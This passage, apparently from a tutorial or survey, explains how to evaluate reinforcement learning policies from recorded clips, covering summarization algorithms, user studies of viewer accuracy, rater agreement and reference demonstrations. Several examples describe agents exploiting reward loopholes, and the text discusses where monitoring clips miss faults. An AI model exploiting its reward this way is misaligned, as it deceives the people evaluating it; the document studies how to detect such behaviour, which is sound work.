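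Whether a behaviour is unwanted depends on what the designer wants. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone comparing learning algorithms may not care whether a policy exploits a loophole, because finding one shows that the algorithm is good at earning reward. A researcher might therefore accept the Qbert score as a result about the algorithm, while someone who wanted a program that plays Qbert would reject it. A researcher who only wants a humanoid to move quickly might accept one that walks backwards, but an animator probably wouldn't.

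The designer also has to understand the behaviour they observe. Human judges once thought a simulated robot hand was grasping an object when it was only hovering between the object and the camera. A designer can also mistake good behaviour for bad. A Go expert who saw only Move 37 might have taken it for an error and changed a reward that was working.

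## Which rollouts should be shown?

Testing a policy may produce thousands of episodes, but a viewer may have only a few minutes, so someone has to choose which clips to show. Two careful people could reach opposite conclusions about the same policy if they saw different clips. A *policy summary* is a small set of clips meant to convey how a policy behaves overall.

### Best, worst, random and spread-out runs

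The simplest choice is the run with the highest return, which shows what the policy can do but not how often it does it. The best Qbert runs, for instance, would all show the policy exploiting the bug, although it usually failed to do so. Conversely, the worst runs can make a rare failure look normal.

Both choices also rank the runs by return, so a strange reward produces a strange ranking. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) trained policies to play Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then over a river by jumping between logs. One policy lost 10,000 points for each death in the river and 200 for each life lost any other way. In 2,000 test games it never died in the river, but it never completed the first level either. Cars killed 3,604 of its frogs, and the other 2,396 ran out of moves.

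The game also deducted 1 point for each step. Suppose cars hit all three frogs in one game after 30 steps each, while in another game each frog uses up its 100 moves. The first game loses 90 points for steps and the second loses 300, so the first scores higher. A viewer who saw only the lowest-scoring games would think the policy was timid, and one who saw only the higher-scoring games might think it was reckless.

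Random runs avoid this problem and show typical behaviour fairly, because common situations appear about as often as they occur. But most of what a policy does may be dull. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. If a 1,000-step episode contains one dangerous moment, five random, non-overlapping 40-step clips have only a 20% chance of including it. Showing only the start of a run is worse, because the viewer never sees situations that arise late.

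A tester can also spread the runs over different starting states, such as the squares around the garden robot's flower bed. This guarantees some variety, but only in what the tester thought to vary. The runs may soon merge into the same route, and viewers spend as much time watching runs from a rare starting state as from a common one.

### Choosing moments by what is at stake

Amir and Amir wrote an algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, that looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. It uses *action values*, which many reinforcement learning algorithms learn during training. The action value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the discounted return the policy will collect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

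I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The algorithm then builds a summary while the policy runs. These are the settings from the paper's experiments with a Pac-Man game, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts:

1. Run the policy for 50 simulated games and calculate the importance of every state it visits.
2. Keep a list of up to five states. Once the list is full, a new state gets in only if it beats the lowest score on the list, and it replaces that state.
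3. Save 40 consecutive states around each entry, made up of the 29 before it, the state itself and the 10 after it, so that viewers can see what led up to the decision and what followed.
4. After adding a state, wait 50 steps before considering another, so that the clips don't overlap.

Suppose a driving policy can steer left, go straight or steer right, and visits these three states:

| Situation | Action values | Importance |
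|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Edge of a cliff | 5, 2, −10 | 15 |
| Already sliding off the road | −8, −8.5, −9 | 1 |

The cliff edge ranks far above the others because one wrong turn there would be a disaster. The slide ranks low, even though the car is in serious trouble, because every action is bad by then and the choice between them makes little difference. HIGHLIGHTS therefore tends to leave out states in which the policy has already failed, unless they fall within the 10 steps after an important one.

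This can make a policy look better than it is. A policy usually takes the action with the highest value, so the cliff-edge clip will probably show the car steering to safety. Sequeira and Gervasio say that the clips HIGHLIGHTS picks are representative of an agent's best performance.

The waiting rule can also miss an important moment. If a state with a score of 6 enters the list at step 100, its clip ends at step 110 and the algorithm skips every state until step 150. A state with a score of 15 at step 130 would not be shown. Amir and Amir designed the algorithm to work during the run because this saves time and memory, and they say it is easy to adapt it to work afterwards. A version that ranked all the states first could avoid this problem.

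The summary can also be repetitive, because the five most important moments in a Pac-Man game might all be narrow escapes from ghosts. The diverse variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary and keeps the one with the higher importance score. Suppose the summary has room for two clips and holds a ghost escape that scores 15 and a power pellet (which lets Pac-Man eat ghosts) that scores 4. If a second ghost escape scores 12, the basic version replaces the pellet with it, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it with the first escape and discards it, so the pellet stays.

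The diverse variant requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two states are. With a poor measure, it could treat two quite different dangers as near-duplicates and discard one. Even so, viewers of its clips were better at telling apart two Pac-Man policies of similar skill than viewers of the basic version's clips.

### Other ways to find a critical moment

The gap between the best and worst action values works badly when a policy has many actions. A driver can almost always steer into a barrier, so the worst action is terrible and the gap is large on a quiet road as well as at a cliff edge. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) subtract the second-best value instead of the worst. The three driving states then score 0.1, 3 and 0.5, which leaves their order unchanged.

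The variant, however, can give a low score to a dangerous state. If two actions are safe and the third is fatal, with values of 5, 5 and −10, the original score is 15 but the variant's score is 0. A viewer who wanted to see how the policy behaves near danger would miss that state.

Other researchers look for *critical states*, but Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that the definition varies among the eight works grouped under that name. One definition uses the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein attribute this approach to a 2018 paper by Huang and colleagues, in their contribution to the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). The entropy of a state is

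H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the actions. It is 0 when the policy always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum, ln N, when it chooses equally among N actions. Dividing by ln N puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its value, the scaled entropy is about 1.00 on the empty road, 0.17 at the cliff edge and 0.93 during the slide. Low entropy therefore picks out the cliff edge, and the slide loses out again.

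Entropy suits policies that provide action probabilities but no action values. However, it measures how strongly the policy prefers an action, not how much the choice matters. A policy that always goes straight on an empty road has an entropy of 0 there, so hours of uneventful driving could qualify as critical.

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) present a more recent method that scores whole runs. At each step, they multiply the gap between the best and worst actions by a second term, then average the results over the run. Of the several second terms they tried, including one based on entropy, the best was the estimated value of the current state divided by that of the run's final state, ignoring any minus sign. They treat this ratio as a measure of progress towards the goal.

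They tested the new score on runs from throughout training in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The five runs ranked highest by the plain gap had an average return of 117 and all lasted the full 1,000 steps, which suggests that the craft hovered or wandered instead of landing. The five ranked highest by the new score had an average return of 207 and lasted an average of 319 steps.

This is a useful warning about the plain gap, but a weaker argument for the new score. Anyone who wants runs with high returns can sort them by return, and those runs have the same faults as any selection of best runs. Some of the runs also came from earlier versions of the policy, so they may not show how the finished one behaves. Clifford and colleagues say that the method is less informative for a fully trained policy, because most of its runs are about equally good.

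The other half of the method may help a viewer more. At each step of the chosen run, it makes the policy take a different action, then lets the policy continue from there. Comparing the outcomes shows whether the original choice was a good one. In LunarLander, every alternative to the run ranked highest by the new score earned less than that run, while some alternatives to the run ranked highest by the plain gap earned more.

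### Dangers missing from the value estimates

A deeper problem with all the scores based on action values is that the values come from the policy's own training. Suppose steering right at the cliff edge would be worth −10, but the policy has never tried it and estimates 4.8. If the other two estimates are 5.0 and 4.9, the cliff edge gets a score of 0.2, the same as the empty road. HIGHLIGHTS would leave it out, although a tester most needs to see unrecognised dangers like this one.

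Better training would correct that estimate, but it can't help when the reward leaves something out. When the garden robot stands one square south of the flower bed, going north tramples the flowers and going east avoids them. Both moves lie on a six-step route, so they have equal value even if the estimates are perfect, and the importance score doesn't single out this square. Selecting clips by value therefore tends to miss the faults that make watching a policy worthwhile.

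Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if at least one had learned about the danger. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) propose using human judgement instead. People would each program an agent for the task, and researchers would look at which situations the programs distinguish. If several gardeners' programs check for flowers before each step, a summary should probably show what the robot does near flowers.

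Sequeira and Gervasio use a broader set of measures, which they call *interestingness elements*. Some of these count how often the policy visited each state. Frequently visited states show its usual behaviour, while rarely visited ones may show situations it has hardly practised. Counts don't depend on value estimates, so they can reveal a danger the policy hasn't learned about, but they can also pick out states that are irrelevant to the task, such as a dead end in a maze.

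They use entropy too, but also look at the states where it is high. A policy that spreads its choices evenly may not have learned what to do, so it may need more training or human help in these states.

Their set also includes *local minima*, states for which every state the agent has seen follow them has an equal or higher estimated value. A car sliding off the road would be a local minimum if its situation could only stay the same or improve from there, so this measure can find the kind of trouble that HIGHLIGHTS ranks low. A local maximum is the reverse, such as when a frog gets home.

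Another element is a clip that runs from a minimum to a maximum, to show how the policy gets out of trouble. The program scores each route by multiplying its probability by the estimated value of its final state, and ends the clip where the highest-scoring route ends. A route with probability 0.5 to a state worth 10 scores 5, so it beats a route with probability 0.2 to a state worth 20, which scores 4. This favours likely recoveries, so the viewer may not see what happens when the policy fails to recover.

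To avoid near-duplicates, they choose the set of clips with the highest score, which is the distance between its two most different clips multiplied by the distance between its two most similar clips. If two sets both have a largest distance of 0.9, but the smallest distance is 0.1 in the first and 0.4 in the second, the first scores 0.09 and the second scores 0.36, so the second is the better choice.

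It also matters whether the recordings were made during or after training. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that data from training can include difficulties that the finished policy no longer encounters, while data collected afterwards better represents what the policy learned. Clips from training can help a developer, but someone deciding whether to use the policy needs clips of the finished version.

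### Choosing clips for what a viewer will infer

A viewer usually wants to predict what the policy will do in situations the clips don't show. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) chose the clips from which a simulated learner could best reconstruct the whole policy, and tested two kinds of learner.

The *imitation* learner assumes that the policy takes similar actions in similar states. The selection program adds examples one at a time, always choosing the example that leaves the learner with the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

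The other learner uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means working out a reward from behaviour. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, and that the policy acts to maximise it. Every action in a clip then rules out some weights. If the policy took action a when it could have taken a′, the weights w must satisfy

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect after taking action a in state s.

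Suppose the garden robot loses 1 point per step, without discounting, and the learner wants to know the penalty f for stepping on the flowers. If the robot takes an eight-step detour instead of a six-step route across the bed, then −8 ≥ −6 − f, so f is at least 2. A clip from the far side of the garden would not narrow the range of f. The program therefore looks for the smallest set of clips that rules out as many weights as the full policy would, and fills any remaining space with random ones.

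But if the learner's features don't include flowers, no clip can teach it about them. The summary also depends on viewers reasoning like the simulated learner. In tests with simulated learners, Lage and colleagues generally got the best reconstructions when they chose the clips for the same kind of learner that later used them. Inverse reinforcement learning worked better in a grid world, while imitation predicted actions better in Pac-Man and in a simulation of HIV treatment. People also seem to reason differently in different tasks, which makes it hard to know which learner to assume.

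These summaries are better for anticipating ordinary behaviour than for finding rare faults, particularly with the imitation learner. If a policy makes a fatal mistake in one state out of 1,000, a learner that gets only that state wrong is still 99.9% accurate, so including that state in the summary would barely improve accuracy.

Choudhury and colleagues (2025) also account for what the viewer already believes. They simulate a viewer who considers many possible rewards, and score each action by dividing its probability under the true reward by its average probability under the rewards the viewer finds plausible. An action with a probability of 0.9 under the true reward and an average of 0.3 under the viewer's guesses scores 3. An action the viewer already expects scores about 1, so the method favours actions that would correct a mistaken belief.

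This has a serious drawback for checking a trained policy, though, because the program plans new demonstrations to teach the viewer the reward instead of showing recordings of the policy. If the policy never learned to act on its reward, like the hopper that stood still, the demonstrations could teach the reward very well and still mislead the viewer about the policy. Choudhury and colleagues had not yet tested the method with people.

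### Comparing two policies

People often watch recordings to choose between two policies, but summarizing each policy separately can be unhelpful. Amitai and Amir point out that two good policies may have the same most important states and act identically in them. The two policies' HIGHLIGHTS clips would then look alike, even if the policies differed in many other states.

Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one policy and checks at every step which action the other would take. When the actions differ, the second policy controls a copy of the simulation for five steps in Frogger or ten on a simulated highway. The program records where each policy ends up, then returns the second policy to the point of disagreement and continues. Afterwards the policies swap roles, because the leading policy determines which situations come up.

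Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars might overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. To rank the disagreements, the program first rescales each policy's action values to run from 0 to 1, since two policies may use very different scales. It values a state by adding the two policies' estimates, and the importance of a disagreement is the difference between the values of the two final states:

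importance = |V(final state of policy 1) − V(final state of policy 2)|

If the policies rate one final state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is |1.7 − 0.5| = 1.2. The importance is 0 for the cars that overtake on different sides and then meet again.

Adding the estimates can give a disagreement an importance of 0 when the policies have different priorities. Suppose one policy favours speed and the other favours safety. The fast car reaches a risky position, which the speed policy rates at 0.9 and the safety policy at 0.2. The cautious car reaches a safe position, which the speed policy rates at 0.2 and the safety policy at 0.9. Both totals are 1.1, so the importance is 0. Yet Amitai and Amir give the choice between a faster and a safer car as a reason to compare policies. The formula works best when both policies have roughly the same goal and one is better at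 achieving it.

The method also misses mistakes that both policies make. It needs a simulator because it has to return to an earlier state to try the other option, which a real robot usually can't do.

### Letting the viewer ask for a clip

Unlike these methods, which choose what to show, ASQ-IT lets the viewer search stored highway rollouts for the behaviour they want to see (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025). It first records many rollouts and labels each state with simple facts, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The viewer then uses menus to set conditions for the start and end of a clip and for the stretch between them.

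The program turns these choices into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. For example, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stays behind a car throughout, and ends in lane 4. The formula is

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step" and U means "until". The program reads through a recording until it finds a point where a matching clip could end, and then works backwards to find where it starts.

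The menus allow 30,000 queries for the highway and nearly 11 billion for Frogger. Users can also investigate odd behaviour with them. Amitai and colleagues noticed that their Frogger policy sometimes moved down, away from its goal, for no obvious reason. A user can ask for clips in which the frog moves down although the road ahead is clear, and see what the clips have in common.

ASQ-IT needs no action values, so a user can search for behaviour that the reward ignores. But an expert has to choose the labels in advance, so users can't ask about flowers unless someone has defined a label for them. Users also have to suspect a fault before they can look for it. If a search finds nothing, the behaviour didn't occur in the recorded runs but might still occur in others.

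### Matching the clips to the question

Amir and colleagues argue that the best summary depends on what the viewer needs to decide. Someone looking for weaknesses in a search-and-rescue robot may want its most important decisions, while someone choosing between two robots may want to see where they differ. The methods also need different kinds of access to the policy:

| What the viewer wants to know | Clips to show | What the selection needs |
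|---|---|---|
| How does the policy usually behave? | Random runs or frequent states | Recordings |
| How does it handle high-stakes decisions? | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Action values and a measure of similarity |
| Where might it need more training? | Rare or high-entropy states | Visit counts or action probabilities |
| What will it do in situations not shown? | Clips chosen for a simulated learner | The policy's actions across many states, and a guess at how viewers reason |
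| Which of two policies is preferable? | DISAGREEMENTS | Both policies' action values and a simulator that can go back |
| Does a suspected fault occur? | ASQ-IT | Labelled recordings |

Several of these methods work poorly for language-model agents. Each action may be a whole message, so there are endless possible actions and the worst is nearly always terrible. This makes the gap between best and worst almost meaningless. Entropy is also a poor fit, because two messages with different wording can do the same thing and still count as different actions. Searching the logs for specific events is more promising. For example, a tester could look for every run in which the agent deleted a file before making a backup, without needing action values.

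Whichever method someone uses, they should tell viewers how they chose the clips and how often such situations occur. Amir and Amir noticed that people sometimes chose an agent based on a single event, and recommended conveying how likely each situation is so that viewers don't give it too much or too little weight. Viewers should interpret a clip of a near miss differently if near misses happen once in ten runs rather than once in ten thousand. Showing a few random runs as well would let viewers compare the selected clips with the policy's ordinary behaviour.

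## How well do people judge a policy from recordings?

Clips help only if the people watching them reach the right conclusions. Researchers have tested this mostly with simple games and paid online participants, who read the rules, passed a quiz, studied examples of the policy's behaviour and then answered questions about it.

### Picking the better policy

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man policies for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes; the policies' average scores were about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830. Participants watched clips of two policies at a time, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better one. In the first experiment, each of 40 people saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, clips chosen at random and clips from the start of play.

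The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and these odds were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips. For example, if 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, their odds would be 1.5. The odds with HIGHLIGHTS clips would then be about 3.6, or 78% correct.

The odds ratio was 12.09 compared with clips from the start of play. The opening clips misled people most when they compared the weakest policy with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often described the strongest policy as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect it took more chances early in the game.

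The advantage over random clips was less consistent, and in the first experiment it was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs. In a second experiment with 48 people, the advantage was larger, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. When Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS and random results from both experiments, the difference was significant for every pair.

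People find it harder to pick the better policy when both play reasonably well. Amitai and Amir used three Frogger policies with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. They randomly assigned 74 participants to watch either HIGHLIGHTS clips of each policy or DISAGREEMENTS clips, which show what two policies do from the same starting point. The HIGHLIGHTS group struggled to pick the better policy even when it scored twice as much as the other. Some called the best policy indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs without an obvious plan.

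The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better than the HIGHLIGHTS group on all three pairs. Some of the improvement may come from seeing both policies side by side, since the HIGHLIGHTS group watched a separate video for each. The correct answer is also less certain for the two weaker policies, because their scores are close and each is an average of only ten games.

In a second experiment, 45 people watched pairs of cars on a simulated highway and said which car showed a given trait more strongly, such as keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS clips were significantly better for only one pair of cars, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane, so it seemed to prefer that lane. DISAGREEMENTS clips had a similar problem with another car. Its lane was empty in some clips, so it drove fast and seemed not to care about keeping its distance. Each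 summary had only five clips, so viewers can easily mistake a coincidence for a preference.

### Predicting what a policy will do

People may need only a rough impression to choose between two policies, but they need more detailed knowledge to predict a policy's actions. Lage and colleagues showed 147 people a page of example states with the action the policy took in each, then asked them to predict its actions in nine new states. One task was a simulated HIV treatment with the medical names disguised, and the other was a grid of coloured squares. The researchers chose the examples for either an imitation learner, which copies actions from similar states, or a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning to work out the reward.

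| Task | Examples chosen for imitation | Examples chosen for IRL | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% correct |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% correct |

In the HIV task, people got about one more prediction in nine right with the better examples. In the grid task, the choice of examples made no significant difference. This is surprising because the researchers had picked examples and test states on which their simulated learners showed a large difference. Those learners predicted 67% to 100% of the actions correctly when the examples suited them, so people learned much less from the same information.

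Afterwards, participants explained how they had made their predictions. In the HIV task, 78% described matching each new patient to a similar example, which helps explain why the imitation examples worked better. In the grid task, people who described working out the policy's goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described matching. But these groups had only 20 and 11 people, and someone who understood the policy may also have been better at explaining their reasoning. Some participants thought the policy was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to the colours.

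Even with the better examples, the average participant predicted fewer than half of the actions correctly. A tester should therefore be cautious when someone who has watched a few clips claims to know what a policy will do in a new situation.

### Adding explanations to the clips

A *saliency map* colours the parts of the screen that most affected the policy's choice of action. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether such maps help viewers. They trained three Pac-Man policies. One policy's reward was the normal game score, another's counted only power pellets, and the third's added a penalty for being caught by a ghost. They then split 133 people into four groups, who watched random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without a green saliency map over the picture.

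Each person compared three pairs of policies and chose the better player in each. The average shares of correct choices were:

| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people who watched random clips without maps did little better than chance. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips made a significant difference without maps, but adding maps did not help significantly with either kind of clip. The increase from 54% to 65% was suggestive (p = 0.062). If the maps had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 6% of the time.

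Participants also picked out the objects that mattered most to each policy. Better clips helped them do this, but maps did not. There was weak evidence that maps improved written descriptions of the policies' strategies among participants who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.088).

Many viewers may have ignored the maps. On average, fewer than a third of the reasons people gave in the object task mentioned the green areas, and the share was even lower when they compared policies. The maps also changed as the video played, which made them hard to follow. Participants with training in AI seemed to benefit more, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

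A saliency map shows which pixels affected a choice, but a viewer still has to work out how they affected it. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried a more direct explanation. They built policies that estimate a separate action value for each part of the reward and add them up:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

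A bar chart then shows the parts of an action's estimated value. For example, if a car's estimated value for moving right is made up of 5 for speed, 2 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane, the total is 8 and speed contributes most.

In experiments with 127 people for the highway environment and 159 for Pac-Man, participants judged whether each policy gave more weight to one of two rewards or weighted them equally. In both environments, people who saw still images with bars answered more accurately than people who watched videos without bars. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped participants more than random clips only in Pac-Man.

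Scores with and without bars differed widely for a car that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Without bars, 18% of people who watched random clips and 26% of those who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips answered correctly. With bars, 44% and 55% did. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so the videos alone may have misled people, perhaps because lane changes are easier to see than small changes in speed. But each group had only about 30 people, so the low scores could also be due to chance.

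Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited this task too well, since they nearly show the answer. The bars also cover only what is in the reward, so the garden robot's chart would have no bar for flowers. An engineer has to build the separate estimates into the policy before training it.

ASQ-IT, the tool for searching stored rollouts, relies more on the viewer. Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could understand its queries. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants matched queries to videos or descriptions in six multiple-choice questions. They were about 90% accurate on four of the questions, compared with 25% for guessing. About 90% of the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

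That experiment shows that people can use the menus, but not that they understand the policy any better. A second study gave people with some knowledge of AI a debugging task. Amitai and colleagues report that participants identified faulty behaviour better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary, and that they used ASQ-IT to form and test their own ideas about what the policy was doing.

### Deciding whether an update helped

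Developers often have to decide whether a new version of a policy is better than the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this decision with 280 participants, using a policy that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small grid. In each of five rounds, a participant corrected the policy's actions, and the program proposed a new policy that agreed better with the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. A control group got each new policy automatically, without a demonstration.

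One group watched both policies on the board they had just corrected, another watched them on a random board, and a third watched them on the board where their scores differed most. The better policy was defined as the one with the higher average score over 18 boards. Participants knew the scoring rules.

When an update was harmful, people who saw the board with the biggest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time. People who saw the corrected board rejected it only 42.0% of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could make the policy worse. They may have watched the policy improve on one board and assumed it had improved everywhere.

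Showing people the biggest difference also led them to turn down more improvements. When the researchers counted only the score on the corrected board, these people turned down 22.3% of the improvements, compared with 10.2% for people who saw the corrected board itself.

This way of choosing a board is also hard to use, because it requires the true scores of both policies on every board. Someone who had those scores could work out which policy was better without asking a viewer. Like choosing clips by action values, this method can miss faults that the score doesn't measure.

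### Confidence and satisfaction

Viewers aren't good at telling how well they have judged a policy. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips were better at comparing the medium policy with the strongest than people who watched random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't take into account what a short summary leaves out, because they don't know it is missing.

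Other experiments found similar results. Reward bars made people more accurate than videos did, but not more confident or satisfied. DISAGREEMENTS clips improved accuracy in Frogger without significantly changing confidence or satisfaction. In the study of policy updates, people who saw the corrected board missed most of the harmful updates. They were still about as satisfied as people who saw the biggest difference, and they rated their demonstrations higher for showing how their corrections had changed the policy.

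Satisfaction sometimes goes along with accuracy. In the object task, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more accurate and more satisfied than those who watched random clips. But a developer who asks viewers only whether the clips were helpful won't learn whether they judged the policy correctly.

### What these experiments leave out

Someone who checks a policy before using it needs to know how often viewers catch a faulty policy and how often they reject a sound one. Most of the experiments asked different questions, and most took their correct answers from a score or a reward:

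| Study | Question for participants | How researchers decided the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir | Which policy plays better? | Game score |
| Amitai and Amir | Which plays better, or shows a trait more strongly? | Game score or reward function |
| Lage and colleagues | What will the policy do next? | The policy's own action |
| Huber and colleagues | Which plays better, and what matters to it? | Game score and a prepared answer key |
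| Septon and colleagues | Which reward does the policy care about more? | Reward settings, plus the Pac-Man policies' values and actions |
| Solomon and colleagues | Did the update help? | Score on the test boards |

Recordings are most useful for finding behaviour that the score doesn't reflect. An experiment can't test this use if it treats the higher-scoring policy as the better one. In CoastRunners, for example, it would mark a viewer correct for preferring the burning boat, which scored higher, to a slower boat that finished the race.

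The 72.7% figure from Solomon and colleagues is the closest of these results to a fault-detection rate, but the harmful updates in their study all had lower scores. The ASQ-IT debugging study was aimed more directly at fault detection. Few experiments seem to plant a known fault in a high-scoring policy and then count how many viewers find it.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. Suppose that 10 of 100 policies are faulty. One viewer approves everything, while a more careful viewer catches 70% of the faulty policies but also rejects 20% of the sound ones:

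| Viewer | Faulty policies caught | Sound policies rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
| Careful | 7 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 79% |

The careful viewer makes more mistakes overall but is much more useful if a faulty policy could injure someone. Even so, 3 of the 75 policies this viewer approves are faulty.

An experiment with the two garden robots, whose returns are equal, could measure how often clips show a fault and how often viewers notice it. Researchers would show some people clips of the careful robot and others clips of the trampling one, without mentioning flowers, and ask whether they would let that robot into their garden. They should also record whether the clips showed the flower bed. If clips have a 20% chance of showing a fault, and viewers notice a visible fault 90% of the time, viewers will catch only 18% of the faulty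 policies. Better clips could raise this to 90%, but even viewers who noticed every visible fault would catch only 20%.

### Making ratings dependable

Some of the precautions in these experiments would also help a team that rates its own policies. The first is to write down what counts as good behaviour before anyone watches the recordings. Huber and colleagues prepared a scoring key before their study began. For the policy rewarded only for power pellets, naming the pellets or Pac-Man gained a point, and naming anything else lost one. A team checking the garden robot could decide in advance that touching the flower bed is a failure and that a slow route is acceptable. Otherwise, a rater who likes the robot might excuse minor damage to the flowers after seeing it.

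A list of known faults will miss surprising ones, so raters also need space to report anything odd. Huber and colleagues also asked for written descriptions and had someone outside the research team sort them into categories.

Raters should not know which policy they are watching or how well it scored. A developer who knows a clip comes from the new version may look harder for improvements. Amir and Amir removed the game score from their clips, and Huber and colleagues blacked out the bottom half of the screen to hide it. Covering part of the screen can also hide faults, so someone should check that the covered area doesn't contain anything the raters need.

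The order of the clips should be random as well. Raters get tired, and they may judge an ordinary policy harshly after watching an excellent one. If the new policy always came second, or always appeared on the right, these effects could look like a difference between the policies. Amir and Amir randomised the order of the pairs and the side of the screen each policy appeared on.

Having several raters makes it possible to check whether they apply the rules in the same way. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading when faults are rare, because two raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

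κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters each mark 10 of 100 clips as faulty, but only 4 of these are the same clips, they agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither marked, or 88% of the clips. By chance, they would both mark a clip as faulty 1% of the time and both approve it 81% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

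Agreement between raters is informative only if they work separately. Lage and colleagues had one researcher classify the participants' explanations and another verify the results, which can catch slips but doesn't show whether two people would independently reach the same answer. Raters who agree can also be wrong. For example, everyone who watched the Frogger clip could have agreed that the best policy was indecisive.

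The team also has to decide how to combine the ratings. If three raters each catch 70% of faulty policies and reject 20% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent, the possible rules give very different results:

| Rule for rejecting a policy | Faulty policies caught | Sound policies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One rater objects (only one rater) | 70% | 20% |
| At least two of three object | 78% | 10% |
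| Any one of three objects | 97% | 49% |

A majority vote improves both rates. Letting any rater block a policy catches nearly every fault but rejects about half of the sound policies, so a single objection makes more sense as a reason to investigate than as a final decision. In practice, the gains will be smaller because raters tend to make the same mistakes, and adding raters won't help if the clips don't show the fault.

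A team can estimate how accurate its raters are by mixing clips with known faults, and clips that experts have judged sound, into the recordings they review. If the raters miss half of the known faults, their approval of a new policy is weak evidence that the policy has no faults. The test clips should look like the others, or the raters may recognise them and watch more carefully than usual.

A team that asks people to rate recordings should report which policies it left out before the rating began. Suppose one training method produces a successful policy in nine runs out of ten and another does so in three. If raters see only the successful policies, they can compare how the policies do the task without the failures dominating their judgement, which helps when choosing between two styles of walking, for example. But they might prefer the second method for its smoother walk without knowing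 that it usually fails. The filter also removes every policy that behaved sensibly but narrowly missed the target, and keeps any that passed by exploiting a fault in the success test. The team should therefore report each method's success rate next to its ratings, and someone should watch a sample of the failures too.

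## How can a policy be compared with a demonstration of the intended behaviour?

Someone who thinks a clip looks wrong is comparing it with their own idea of how the task should go, and other viewers may have different ideas. A reference demonstration gives them all the same standard. They can compare the policy with it by playing the two videos side by side or, with more effort, by working out which reward would explain each recording.

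### Watching both from the same start

The policy and the demonstrator should begin in the same state with the same goal. Otherwise, their behaviour may differ only because their situations differ. In a simulator, a tester can reset to the first state of the demonstration, run the policy, and look for the point where the recordings diverge. If the gardener walks three squares east and then three north, the trampling robot diverges at its first step and is on the flowers at its second.

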